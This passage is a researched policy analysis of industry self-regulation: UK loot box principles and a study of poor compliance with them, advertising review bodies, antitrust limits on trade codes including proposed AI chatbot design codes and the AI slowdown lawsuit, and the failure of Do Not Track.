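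The British culture department, DCMS, asked for evidence about loot boxes in September 2020. In its *Government response to the call for evidence on loot boxes*, published in July 2022, ministers acknowledged the limits of that evidence and chose not to legislate. Instead, they asked companies to protect players better and promised the government would "not hesitate to consider legislative options" if they didn't.

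On 18 July 2023 the games industry's trade body, Ukie, published eleven principles and gave companies a year to adopt them. Some were general, such as a promise to support better research, but others were specific enough for an outsider to test. Ukie said companies that ignored the principles could face "severe fines" and "delisting" from app stores, according to mobilegamer.biz's *Accusations fly as researcher claims UK loot box regulations are failing*. The department supported the principles and, in the UK government's *Loot boxes in video games*, welcomed independent academic checks on how well companies followed them. It also kept its decision not to legislate under review, according to *Loot boxes*, a summary by the law firm CMS.

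Ukie could not carry out its threat because the principles gave it no power to fine anyone or remove a game. The ESRB, by contrast, can fine publishers under a contract they sign. Ukie depended on app stores and rating bodies, which could enforce only their own rules. Xiao and Lund point out that none of those rules required a parent's consent for loot boxes. Both app stores and rating bodies required companies to disclose that a game contained loot boxes, but exempted older games. Only the app stores required companies to disclose the odds.

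### What Xiao and Lund measured

Xiao and Lund listed the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Britain on 18 January 2024 and again on 18 July 2024, when the one-year grace period ended. They examined the games on each list over the following months. A researcher downloaded each game, claimed to be 17 if asked for an age, and spent an hour exploring as much of the game as possible, especially its shop. They found loot boxes in 83 of the January games and 81 of the July games.

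They tested three principles:

- Principle 1 requires controls that stop under-18s from buying loot boxes without the consent or knowledge of a parent or guardian.
- Principle 4 requires companies to disclose, before a player downloads a game, that it contains paid loot boxes.
- Principle 5 requires companies to disclose the odds of getting each kind of reward.

Only Principle 1 was new. British advertising rules already covered loot box disclosure, and Apple already required companies to disclose odds, so the games should have met the other two principles in January.

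Xiao and Lund preregistered the study, publishing their method and their standards for judging the results in advance. They would call 95% compliance satisfactory and anything below 80% inadequate. They also invited DCMS and Ukie to say beforehand how they would interpret different results, but both declined.

| Share of games with loot boxes that … | January 2024 | July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped under-18s from buying without parental consent | 0–9.8% | 0–12.5% |
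| Disclosed loot boxes on their App Store page | 9.6% | 23.5% |
| Disclosed odds for at least one loot box | 59.0% | 63.0% |
| Disclosed odds for every loot box found | 13.3% | 8.6% |

No game had a parental approval step specifically for loot box purchases. The higher figures in the first row count games that barred 17-year-olds altogether, even if their age checks were easy to get around. In *Coin Master*, for example, the only button on the screen confirmed that the player was over 18.

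The researcher had initially stopped at Apple's payment page and so might have missed a consent request that appeared only when a player spent in-game currency on a loot box. Xiao and Lund therefore went back to nearly all the July games with loot boxes and paid, but still found no effective request for parental consent.

The two rows on odds differ so much because many games disclosed the odds for their main loot box but not for lesser ones. The 8.6% figure is the right measure of compliance with Principle 5, which covers every paid loot box, but readers could take it to mean that almost no games disclosed any odds. The disclosures also varied in quality. Xiao and Lund accepted "<1%" as a disclosure, but not "Very Low Chance", which *Guns of Glory* used.

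### What happened to the reported games

On 25 June 2024 Xiao sent Ukie and DCMS a list of the January games that broke Principle 4 or 5, with screenshots, and asked them to act. Ukie did not reply, but DCMS later told him that it understood Ukie had contacted the app stores.

Of the 83 January games with loot boxes, 81 broke at least one of the two disclosure principles. All 81 were still available after 18 July. Three no longer appeared to contain loot boxes, and the other 78 still broke at least one principle. Eleven games had begun to disclose that they contained loot boxes, some after Xiao complained to regulators in other countries. None of the games that had failed to disclose all their odds had started disclosing them all.

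The two games that followed both principles came from Electronic Arts and Hutch Games, which had belonged to the government's working group on the principles. The British advertising regulator had already ruled against both companies for failing to disclose loot boxes. But some companies that helped write the principles also broke them. Electronic Arts left out some of the odds in another game, *Golf Clash*, and two other members, Activision Blizzard King and Take-Two, also had games that did not comply.

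### Ukie's objections

Ukie told mobilegamer.biz that the sample was narrow, that Apple's store was outside the industry's standard rating system, and that Xiao and Lund had overlooked the parental controls built into devices. It also criticised the study's tone and what it called a "lack of peer review", and stressed that it was "not a regulator".

The objection about parental controls is the strongest. Apple's Ask to Buy feature sends a child's purchases to a parent for approval. Xiao and Lund deliberately left it out because a parent has to switch it on, and it usually shows only that the child wants to buy currency, not that the child will spend it on loot boxes. They also reason that the principle would have added nothing if existing controls were enough. One game, *Dragon Ball Z Dokkan Battle*, asked players not to use the feature because it could cause errors.

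The wording of Principle 1 partly supports Ukie's objection, however. Under it, companies should "make available" controls and introduce them to parents through "unboxing", which sounds more like setting up a new phone than starting a game. On that reading, many games might have complied through Apple's controls. But the objection doesn't apply to Principles 4 and 5, because parental controls don't show players the odds.

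The sample was limited to one store, and Xiao and Lund warn against applying its results to less popular games. They expect those games to do worse because researchers and regulators have paid them less attention. Even if the rules work elsewhere, their failure matters most in the games on which players spend the most.

Reviewers approved the method in March 2024, and Dienes (2025), in *Self regulation by gaming companies for the use of loot boxes*, recommended the completed study in April 2025, so the complaint about peer review is unfounded. One reviewer agreed with Ukie about the tone and suggested replacing phrases such as "compliance is abysmal", but thought the evidence justified the conclusions. Xiao is also a campaigner who has filed complaints against several of these companies. His advance commitments and public screenshots make that less of a concern, because anyone can check his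 coding.

### Apple's odds rule in Britain and China

Apple requires every game that sells loot boxes to "disclose the odds of receiving each type of item" before purchase. In June 2021, Xiao and colleagues found odds for at least one loot box in 48 of 75 British games, or 64%. In *Gaming the system*, Xiao, Henderson and colleagues reported a comparable figure of 95.6% of 91 games in 2020 for China, where the law also requires disclosure. Apple's rule applied in both countries, so the obvious explanation for the difference is that companies took the law more seriously.

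But the two lists contained mostly different games. Xiao and colleagues also checked 35 games with loot boxes from the Chinese sample that were available in Britain. In each country, 33 disclosed odds. If companies had disclosed odds only where the law required it, fewer of these games should have disclosed them in Britain.

One explanation is that companies that sell in China build a version that satisfies Chinese law and release it everywhere, in which case the law caused the British disclosures too. Another is that the games popular in China differ in ways that make disclosure more likely. For example, 66% of the Chinese games with loot boxes told players that the odds changed as they bought more boxes, compared with 35% of the British ones, so the designs may have differed. Xiao and colleagues add that cultural differences might have contributed. The law is probably part of the explanation,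 but a British law might not raise the rate to 95.6%.

The Chinese law also did not make the odds easy to find. Only 21% of the disclosures inside Chinese games were reasonably prominent, meaning that the odds appeared automatically or behind a button that mentioned them, compared with 10% in Britain. *8 Ball Pool* put a link to its odds at the bottom of its settings menu, where one of the study's researchers missed it. Players who find the odds may not act on them. In a Chinese survey, 16% of players said they had spent less on loot boxes after seeing the odds.

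Apple could have removed games that broke its disclosure rule, but it was a poor choice to enforce the rule because it takes between 15% and 30% of every loot box sale. Unlike a supermarket that drops one brand of beer, Apple would have given up income by removing a game. In January 2024, 41 of the 50 highest-grossing games contained loot boxes, so Apple would have had to discipline many of its best sellers.

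### Breaches that nobody announces

When Seagram broke the distillers' ban on television advertising, rivals, reporters and members of Congress could all see the ads. Game companies that broke the loot box disclosure principles didn't announce it, and a player who can't find the odds in a game doesn't know whether the company left them out or put them behind an unfamiliar button. All the companies could therefore go on supporting the principles even though most were breaking them. Because there was no first open breach, there is no clear point from which to judge whether the restraint survived.

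Quiet breaches also weaken the threat of a law. In Dawson and Segerson's model, the threat works only if the government has set a target and knows whether the industry has met it. The British government had set no target, so no company had reason to think its own breach would be the one to bring in a law.

Nobody inside the system had much reason to count the breaches. A bad result would have strengthened the case for a law that Ukie's members presumably didn't want, and it would have put pressure on Apple to remove profitable games. It would also have embarrassed a government that had supported the principles. Outsiders had to do it, and two earlier counts suggest that the problem was wider than the App Store:

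- In mid-2020 the ESRB and PEGI announced a warning label for games with paid random items, as Xiao (2023) describes in *Beneath the label*. The label was missing from 71% of the popular games with loot boxes that Xiao checked on Google Play, according to Xiao and Lund.
- British advertising rules require advertisements to disclose loot boxes, but more than 90% of social media advertisements for games that contain them did not.

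Outside attention may have led some companies to disclose their loot boxes. In July 2024, 19 of the 68 previously studied games disclosed them on the App Store, but none of the 13 newly studied games did. The second group was small, however, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. They also showed no such difference in how often they disclosed all their odds. Complaints to regulators probably had more effect than publication alone. Hutch Games, for instance, disclosed the loot boxes in *F1 Clash* after Xiao complained to the advertising regulator.

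This sort of checking is slow. Some games on the January list weren't checked until late June, so their makers had five more months to comply than others did. But the checking is fairly objective. Two researchers who independently checked 20 games in the 2021 study agreed every time on whether a game disclosed odds. Ibrahim and colleagues' raters agreed far less often on whether a chatbot had claimed emotions, so quiet breaches of the AI norm would be harder to count, and a company accused of one could more easily dispute the result.

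### Higher age ratings and another warning in 2026

European regulators have since turned to age ratings, which don't depend on companies telling players the odds. In June 2026 PEGI began rating new games with paid random items 16 by default. In October it extended this to existing games sold only online, including *Pokémon Go*, according to VGC's *EA Sports FC and Pokémon Go age ratings bumped to 16* (2026). Germany had adopted similar criteria in 2023, which raised the rating of about one in three affected games, according to Lewis Silkin's *PEGI announces major update to age rating criteria* (2026).

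A company that wants to keep a lower rating now has a reason to remove its loot boxes. Console makers will not release a game without a PEGI rating, and VGC reports that sellers in Britain can't legally sell a game rated 16 to younger children. But PEGI told the June meeting that Apple and Steam are outside its system, so the new ratings may have little effect in the store where Xiao and Lund found the breaches. According to Better Internet for Kids, German raters offered lower ratings to games that switched spending off by default, and only one game did so in two years. This suggests that companies value a lower rating less than the money from loot boxes.

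The British government had commissioned its own evaluation of the principles from the consultancy PUBLIC, with Xiao as an expert adviser. PUBLIC's *Lootboxes* (2026) describes surveys of 2,331 adults and 2,493 schoolchildren and a close examination of 20 games. It found that some app stores had failed to disclose loot boxes, and that far fewer parents knew of their children's purchases than children reported making them. These findings support part of Xiao and Lund's case, but the two studies were not entirely independent because Xiao contributed to both.

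Ministers told the games industry on 4 December 2026 that it must strengthen its loot box protections, according to DCMS's *Government steps up industry pressure on loot box protections* (2026). EconoTimes' *UK Presses Game Industry to Tighten Loot-Box Safeguards for Children* (2026) reports that 45% of the children surveyed had spent money on loot boxes. In a 2022 Gambling Commission survey, 10% of 11- to 16-year-olds said they had. The surveys may have asked different questions, so the higher figure doesn't prove that more children are buying loot boxes.

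The government again gave the task to Ukie, which will lead a four-point plan, according to Indie Tooling's *UK tells games industry to tighten loot box protections for kids* (2026). *UK Loot Box Plan* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the plan is due in late January 2027 and that ministers will consider a law if progress is too slow. Ministers made much the same threat in 2022. The deadline is an improvement, but companies that ignored the 2022 warning faced no consequences, so they have some reason to doubt this one.

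Britain already had laws it could have used. Xiao and Lund argue that hiding loot boxes or their odds misleads consumers and breaks consumer law, but in 2025 they knew of no case that British consumer authorities had brought against a games company over it. Laws elsewhere have had mixed results:

- Belgium applied its gambling law to loot boxes in 2018, but 82 of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games there still sold them in mid-2022.
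- The Dutch consumer authority published guidelines based on existing consumer law, and Xiao (2025), in *Failing to protect the online consumer*, found poor compliance with them.
- South Korea replaced self-regulation with a disclosure law and enforced it. Electronic Arts then gave the odds of one reward as 0.045% instead of "<1%".

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would go further than disclosure and stop games from selling loot boxes to players under 18, according to Petrov's *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games* (2026). The European Parliament and member states still have to agree on the text, including how to decide which games the ban would cover.

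## Advertising review bodies and antitrust law

Hardly anyone in the games industry had a reason to count loot box breaches, but advertisers have a reason to catch rivals' false claims, which can cost them sales. The American advertising industry has relied on this incentive since 1971, when it set up the National Advertising Division (NAD) to rule on whether advertisements are true. Britain's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), founded in 1962, does similar work, but most of its complaints come from the public. Neither body can fine an advertiser, so both need someone else to deal with companies that refuse to follow a ruling.

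### An American complaint from start to finish

NAD is part of BBB National Programs, a non-profit that runs several self-regulation schemes. Under the rules in BBB National Programs' *The Advertising Industry's Process of Voluntary Self-Regulation* (2025), anyone may complain about a national advertisement. A competitor pays between $8,000 and $48,000 to file an ordinary case, depending mainly on its revenue. The advertiser has 15 business days to send evidence for its claims. Each side then has ten business days to respond to the other, and NAD's staff have 20 business days to decide. A case can therefore take 11 weeks even if nobody asks for a meeting.

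If NAD finds a claim misleading or unsupported, it recommends that the advertiser change or drop it. The advertiser has five business days to say whether it will comply or appeal. An appeal panel normally has three members from advertisers, one from an advertising agency and one from outside the industry. Nobody whose employer competes directly with the advertiser may sit on the panel. The distillers' review board, by contrast, consisted of employees of the member companies.

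An advertiser can ignore the National Advertising Division (NAD) without breaking any law. If it doesn't answer or won't follow the ruling, NAD publicises the refusal and sends the file to a government agency, usually the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Olshan's *NAD Expands Its Referral Processes to Include Attorneys General*, a law firm's article, explains that NAD now also refers cases to state attorneys general and to social media platforms such as Meta. In May 2026 NAD referred Iron Rock Ventures, a supplement seller that never said whether it would follow a ruling, to both, according to NutraIngredients' *National Advertising Division refers Iron Rock NAD+ claims to regulators* (2026).

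A referral rarely leads to severe punishment. In one case about influencers' disclosures, described on Advertising Law Updates, a blog by advertising lawyers, the advertiser apparently went back to NAD after being referred, and the FTC decided to take no further action "at this time". The company ended up roughly where it would have been if it had cooperated from the start. According to the blog, advertisers can at least expect to hear from the FTC after a referral, and that is usually enough to send them back to NAD.

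Some large companies still refuse to follow NAD's recommendations. LG Electronics declined to follow those on its "perfect black" and "infinite contrast" claims for televisions, according to Advertising Law Updates. LG had appealed, withdrawn the appeal and asked NAD to reopen the case because of new evidence. NAD referred the case to the FTC, as it does when a company never replies.

In Dawson and Segerson's model, the government punishes every firm if the industry misses its target. An NAD referral to the FTC, which can already act against deceptive advertising, puts only the company that refused to cooperate at risk. Other firms' compliance therefore doesn't protect that company, and its refusal gives its rivals no reason to stop complying.

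### British rulings and the refusal of advertising space

Complaining to the ASA is free. Its council, most of whose members come from outside advertising, decides whether an advertisement breaks codes written by an industry committee. The trade associations on that committee do not see individual cases, according to the ASA's compliance procedures. If the council upholds a complaint, it tells the advertiser to change or withdraw the advertisement.

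When an advertiser refuses to comply, the ASA's compliance team can ask sellers of advertising space to reject the advertisement. The ASA also issues Ad Alerts, which warn these sellers about advertisers likely to break the code. A newspaper that refuses one misleading advertisement loses little, much like a supermarket that drops one brand of beer. Television and radio stations have less choice. Their licences require them to follow the ASA's rulings, and Ofcom, the broadcasting regulator, can penalise a station that doesn't.

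Media owners can't stop a company from making misleading claims on its own website. The ASA can refer such cases to Trading Standards, the consumer protection service run largely by local councils. The ASA's *Trading Standards referrals* lists advertisers that were "unwilling or unable" to follow the rules after other sanctions had failed. As in America, a referral doesn't guarantee an investigation, because Trading Standards decides for itself whether to open one.

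A ruling against one company may also have little effect on how others behave. After the ASA's loot box rulings against Electronic Arts and Hutch Games, most of their competitors' games still broke the disclosure rules.

### How many advertisers comply

The ASA describes advertisers that won't or can't cooperate as a small minority. NAD's parent organisation, BBB National Programs, is similarly vague. Its *FTC Stats On NAD Referrals* (2019) reports that a "high percentage" of advertisers comply and a handful refuse each year. Olshan cites a "reported" compliance rate of 97%, which presumably comes from NAD itself.

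The case totals in BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2025* (2026) allow a rough check of the 97% figure. NAD closed 143 cases in 2025 and referred 12 of them to government. Another 25 gave the advertiser no ruling to follow, because NAD either found the claims justified or closed the case for administrative reasons. Referrals make up about 10% of the remaining 118. The 97% figure may cover other years or leave out advertisers that never took part. The 118 also include follow-up checks on earlier rulings, so some advertisers may appear twice.

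By either figure, most companies follow NAD's rulings against them, although NAD cannot force them to. These rates cover only advertisements that were challenged.

### Competitors as inspectors

Competitors brought 106 of the 143 cases. NAD opened 34 after its own monitoring, public interest groups brought three, and consumers brought none.

This makes monitoring cheap for the trade body. Companies already watch their rivals' advertisements, know the products well enough to doubt a false claim, and pay the filing fee and for any tests. In the ten-firm example with rivalry, each adherent loses 0.75 when one firm defects, so a complaint that stops the defection is worthwhile for a single adherent if it costs less than that. Rivalry makes defection more tempting, but it also gives the other firms more reason to report it, though each would prefer that another firm paid the fee.

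But competitors don't report a practice that they share. A games company that complained about another's hidden odds would have drawn attention to its own. They also don't report a practice that doesn't hurt their business, however much it harms customers. If companion chatbots serve lonely people who weren't using general assistants anyway, the assistant makers have little reason to complain about them. NAD partly fills this gap by monitoring for advertising aimed at vulnerable people and for claims that consumers can't check themselves.

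Companies can also use complaints to attack competitors. At least eight of the cases closed in 2025 were AT&T's complaints about T-Mobile or follow-ups to them. That October, AT&T used its victories in a commercial in which the actor Luke Wilson called T-Mobile "the master of breaking promises". NAD demanded that AT&T remove the commercial because NAD's rules forbid companies from using its decisions in advertising (BBB National Programs, 2025). AT&T sued, arguing that the rules were largely not binding (Broadband Breakfast, *AT&T Drops Ad Watchdog Suit*, 2025).

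T-Mobile then cited the lawsuit as its reason for not answering another AT&T complaint, and NAD referred the matter to the FTC and state attorneys general (BBB National Programs). In December NAD withdrew its demand and accepted that the commercial broke no rules, and AT&T dropped the suit (MediaPost, *NAD Retracts Demand That AT&T Pull Ad Criticizing T-Mobile*). A month later NAD's appeal board found that T-Mobile had failed to follow a ruling on its savings claims in a case Verizon had brought (BBB National Programs, *National Advertising Review Board Finds T-Mobile Failed to Comply with Panel Recommendations*, 2026). By September 2026 AT&T and T-Mobile were suing each other for false advertising (Neenan, *T-Mobile Countersuing AT&T for False Ads*, 2026).

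NAD survived the dispute and began 2026 with 42 cases pending, but it had conceded to one of its biggest users. American companies can take false advertising claims directly to court, so they will keep using NAD only while they find it cheaper or quicker than suing.

### Claims in advertisements and the design of products

NAD judges whether advertisements are true and accurate. It does not rule on taste or morality, and it may decline to review a claim that is too technical for it to analyse.

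Within those limits, NAD has already dealt with AI companies. In 2025 it recommended that Microsoft modify a claim about its Copilot assistant, because the supporting study showed only that users felt more productive. By the same reasoning, a company selling AI companions could not defend the slogan "an AI that truly loves you" with a survey of users who felt loved. The company might argue instead that nobody takes such a slogan literally. NAD might also decide that the question of whether an AI can love is too technical for it to review.

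NAD's rules are harder to apply to what the chatbot itself says, because they cover paid commercial messages whose content the advertiser controls. "I'll be lonely if you cancel your subscription" might count, because it is meant to keep a paying customer, but "I was lonely today" probably wouldn't. The rules don't cover a product's memory, voice or personality. A company could therefore follow every ruling by making modest claims in its advertisements, and still let its chatbot claim to have feelings in private conversations.

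An agreement on design would have to restrict more of each company's product. It would probably also need stronger penalties, which can bring competitors into conflict with antitrust law.

### The end of the broadcasters' code

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", examining whether they harm competition overall. Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, without hearing arguments about their benefits.

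The code of the National Association of Broadcasters, the American stations' trade body, barred stations from airing advertisements for spirits, complementing the distillers' own ban on placing them. It also limited the minutes of commercials per hour and how often stations could interrupt a programme. Commercials shorter than 60 seconds could not promote two or more unrelated products. Stations that followed the code could display a seal of good practice.

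Viewers may have liked fewer commercials, but advertisers had to compete for limited airtime. The Justice Department sued in June 1979, arguing that the rules restricted the supply of airtime and raised its price. In March 1982 Judge Harold Greene struck down the rule on multiple products without weighing its benefits. That rule had forced companies that could have fitted two products into 30 seconds to buy more time. Greene left the limits on commercial minutes for a trial, which never took place. The association suspended its advertising rules soon after the decision, settled the case later that year and abolished the code in 1983.

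The Justice Department had not challenged the rule against advertising spirits, but the rule disappeared because it was in the same code as rules that affected the price of airtime. An AI code that combined a ban on AI systems claiming to have feelings with limits on prices or free trials would run the same risk.

Spirits ads nevertheless stayed off network television. The distillers kept their own ban for another 13 years, and when they dropped it, each network separately announced that it would not run the ads. Antitrust law allows a company to decide for itself what it will sell or broadcast, even if its competitors openly make the same choice, as long as the companies haven't agreed to do so.

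### The dressmakers' boycott

The broadcasters' rules restricted the stations that had accepted them, but the Fashion Originators' Guild of America tried to control companies that hadn't joined. Its members designed women's dresses and objected to manufacturers who sold cheap copies of new designs. The law gave dress designs little protection, so the guild's members agreed not to sell to any shop that stocked copies.

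The guild sent inspectors into shops, held hearings, and fined members that broke its rules. About 12,000 retailers signed agreements to cooperate, and more than half did so only because they feared losing their supply. The threat was serious because in 1936 the guild's members sold over 60% of dresses that wholesaled for $10.75 or more.

In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld an FTC order that the guild stop its boycott. The guild argued that copying was wrong and that it was protecting designers from harm. The Court replied that even if state law forbade copying, competitors could not organise their own system to punish it.

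The guild solved the problem in Schelling's model with inspectors, penalties, and shops that shut out defectors, but these methods also made it illegal. The British Portman Group's bulletins work similarly, though under different law and without threatening to cut off a shop's supplies. An American trade body that copied them would need careful legal advice.

### What an AI code could do

Later cases left more room for shared standards. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court considered a buyers' cooperative that had expelled an office supplies shop. It held that courts should automatically condemn such an expulsion only if the group has market power or controls something that competitors need.

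*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned a fire safety association whose electrical code was widely adopted as law. Makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects wiring, recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against allowing plastic conduit. They won by 394 votes to 390. The Court held the largest steel conduit maker liable, but it accepted that private standards can benefit competition if fair procedures stop interested companies from controlling the result.

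By this reasoning, an AI code written only by makers of general assistants would look suspicious, since it would burden companion companies most. A code would be safer if any company could join, companion makers and consumer groups had a real say, and the reasons for each rule were published. Congress has given some protection to bodies that write standards in this open way: if they notify the government, they face ordinary damages instead of the usual triple damages. The protection doesn't cover the companies that take part.

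The table applies these cases to steps that AI companies might take. The risk levels are rough estimates because the result would depend on the companies' market share and the wording of the rule.

| Step | Likely antitrust risk | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| One company bans claimed feelings in its own chatbot | Very low | Each network's refusal of spirits |
| Companies publish an open standard and a label for products that meet it | Low with fair procedures | *Allied Tube* |
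| The trade body expels a member that breaks the standard | Low to moderate, depending on what membership is worth | *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* |
| Companies agree not to rent their models to a companion maker that never joined | High | *Fashion Originators' Guild* |
| Companies threaten to withdraw their apps from stores that carry its chatbot | High | *Fashion Originators' Guild* |

The fourth step would cover developers who rent the companies' models but never made the promise themselves. Each company can do this alone by writing the restriction into its own terms of use. But if one lab kept renting out its models for the restricted use, the others would have little lawful means of acting together to stop it.

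Competitors can still complain to the government together, because American courts generally protect joint requests for official action, even when the motives are selfish. A trade body therefore takes little legal risk by referring a company to the FTC, although referral is a weaker penalty than a boycott.

The content of the rule matters as well. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. It would similarly reject a defense from AI companies that argued only that customers shouldn't have chatbots that act lonely, even if they want them. The companies would do better to argue that chatbots mislead customers when they falsely claim to be human or to have feelings, because preventing deception helps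 competition. That argument is weaker for claims about feelings, since a company that opposes the rule can reply that nobody knows whether those claims are false.

### Officials and lawyers on AI safety agreements

Recent debate has mostly concerned agreements much larger than a design code. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warned that fear of antitrust action might deter AI companies from joint safety testing and other useful cooperation. Companies also lost some official advice in December 2024, when the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors and told companies to consult the statutes and court decisions, according to the American Action Forum, a think tank.

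In February 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC asked the public whether they should issue new guidance. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which favours free markets, asked for "safe harbors", defined kinds of AI safety cooperation that the agencies would promise not to challenge. According to the International Center for Law & Economics, Anthropic said clearer rules would help determine "whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards". In April the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, warned AI companies about unlawful information-sharing and collaboration (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026).

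The dispute grew much sharper in September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown in AI development and an antitrust exemption to permit it. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that asked for both new regulations and an exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. The Trump administration later dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called it a ruse.

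On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow the improvement of their products. The plaintiffs argue that the slowdown would make paid AI subscriptions less valuable (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). Their complaint, *Buist v. Anthropic*, contains no leaked documents. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and OpenAI's public response as acceptance (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They also cite Amodei's remark that some safety talks would need a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk.

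These are allegations, and a court may find that public statements of support don't amount to an agreement. Companies that signed a code on chatbot design could not use that defence. They would have to show that the code was reasonable, which should be easier than defending a slowdown, because they would still compete on price, quality and almost every other feature. But subscribers to a companion chatbot could argue, as the plaintiffs do, that the code had made their product worse.

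Many antitrust lawyers think companies can cooperate on safety without an exemption. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for such work than the debate suggests. The anonymous experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed an exemption but wanted official guidance. One thought a standard-setting organisation could deal with safety under current law. Another pointed out that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition.

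Several of them recommended business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. The department restarted these letters in July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice* (2026). AI companies could submit a draft design code before signing it. A favourable letter would reduce the risk of a government lawsuit but would not stop private plaintiffs like those in *Buist* from suing.

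## Do Not Track and the Better Ads Standards

Online advertisers have promised to limit how they track people and how much they annoy them. In 2012 the industry agreed to honour Do Not Track, a browser signal that asks websites not to follow a user from site to site. Few companies did, and the effort ended in 2019. The Better Ads Standards, a list of formats such as pop-ups that websites shouldn't use, were much more successful. Google's Chrome browser enforced them from 2018 by removing all advertisements from sites that failed to meet them.

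### What the industry promised in 2012

When someone opens a web page, the browser sends the site a few lines of information, such as the user's preferred language. Do Not Track added one more line, asking the site not to track the user. Firefox, Internet Explorer and Safari all offered the setting by April 2011, and Chrome added it in November 2012. The signal could not block tracking, so each site's operator decided how to respond.

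The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, formed a working group in September 2011 to define the Do Not Track signal. On 23 February 2012, the White House announced that leading internet companies and advertising networks were "committing to use Do Not Track technology" from the consortium (W3C, 2012). The Digital Advertising Alliance, a coalition of media and marketing associations, made the promise. According to Arnold & Porter's *Consumers to Control Industry's Cookie Appetite* (2012), the companies that agreed to comply delivered nearly 90% of behavioural advertisements, which are chosen to match a person's browsing. They included Google, Yahoo, Microsoft and AOL.

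The Alliance had promised less than the White House announced. Felten (2012), in *Re: White House event*, compared the two statements for the working group the next day. The Alliance had said only that browser signals would let people express their preferences "under the DAA Principles", its own code. That code mainly stopped companies from using browsing data to choose advertisements, and still let them collect it for purposes such as market research. Privacy campaigners in the working group thought a company that received the signal should not collect the data at all. Companies with 90% of the market had signed up before anyone settled what the commitment required.

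The working group never settled it either. It made faster progress on how a browser should send the signal, and had largely finished that specification in 2013, according to W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018). A separate document, *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (Doty, West and colleagues, 2019), covers what a site should do on receiving the signal. It sets out practices "to which a server may claim adherence". A site that made no such claim could receive the signal correctly and carry on tracking.

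### Microsoft turns the signal on by default

In 2012 Microsoft decided that the next version of Internet Explorer would send the Do Not Track signal unless the user turned it off. AdExchanger's *Do-Not-Track On by Default?* reported that the Alliance then told its members they need not honour signals "fixed by the browser manufacturers".

The advertisers had a reasonable complaint. They had agreed to lose the people who minded tracking enough to change a setting, but Microsoft's default would make them lose nearly everyone who used its browser. However, most people never change a default, so leaving the signal off assumes that users accept tracking, which they haven't said either. The advertisers hadn't specified in their promise which assumption was right.

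Microsoft had gone further than the agreement required, so it was not a defector in the usual sense, but its strictness gave the other companies a reason to abandon the agreement. In September 2013 the Alliance left the working group, shortly after one of the group's chairs had left. W3C promised to continue "with renewed momentum", according to Consumer Watchdog's *Web Standards Group Plans To Continue Do-Not-Track Effort*. Consumer Watchdog reports that when the group later polled its members on whether to continue, Microsoft was among those in favour.

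Yahoo began honouring the signal in 2012 but stopped in 2014, saying that no single standard had emerged. Microsoft stopped sending the signal by default in 2015, which removed the advertisers' main objection but didn't bring them back. Twitter stopped honouring the signal in 2017. W3C closed the working group on 17 January 2019, in a notice sent by Xueyuan (2019). The final version of W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* cites a lack of "sufficient deployment". All the major browsers could send the signal by then, so the lack of deployment was mostly among websites.

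Apple removed the setting from Safari the following month. Sites can recognise a browser by its combination of settings, including Do Not Track (University of Oxford, 2020), so turning on the signal, which most sites ignored, could make users slightly easier to track.

Sites that honoured the Do Not Track signal earned less from the visitors who sent it, because advertisers pay more to reach people whose interests they know. There was no penalty for ignoring the signal, and visitors could hardly tell when a site did so. The Federal Trade Commission could pursue a company that falsely claimed to honour the signal, but not one that had made no claim. A 2013 California law required sites to disclose how they responded to the signal, and many complied by stating in their privacy policies that they didn't respond to it.

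### What a legal duty changed

In 2020 a group of privacy researchers, browser makers and publishers introduced Global Privacy Control, which works almost exactly like Do Not Track. The browser sends one extra line, which the site can technically ignore, but California law requires businesses to obey it.

The California Privacy Protection Agency sets out the duty in its rules, which it is now revising (*Proposed Text of Regulations*, 2026). A business that sells personal information, or shares it for targeted advertising, must treat the signal as a valid request to stop. The request covers the browser or device and any profile linked to it, even one without a name. The signal overrides any earlier permission the user gave that business to sell the data, although the business may point out the conflict.

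These rules settle the question that divided the Do Not Track working group, partly by requiring less than the campaigners wanted. A site may still record what visitors do on its own pages, as long as it doesn't sell or share the data. This probably suits large companies that collect plenty of data themselves. The rules also require whoever provides the signal to make clear that it is meant to opt users out, which makes it harder for businesses to argue that a user didn't intend to opt out.

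California has enforced the duty several times:

- In 2022 the state's attorney general reached a $1.2 million settlement with Sephora, a cosmetics chain, partly because it ignored the signal.
- In 2025 the privacy agency fined Tractor Supply, a farm and garden retailer, $1.35 million for breaches that included ignoring it.
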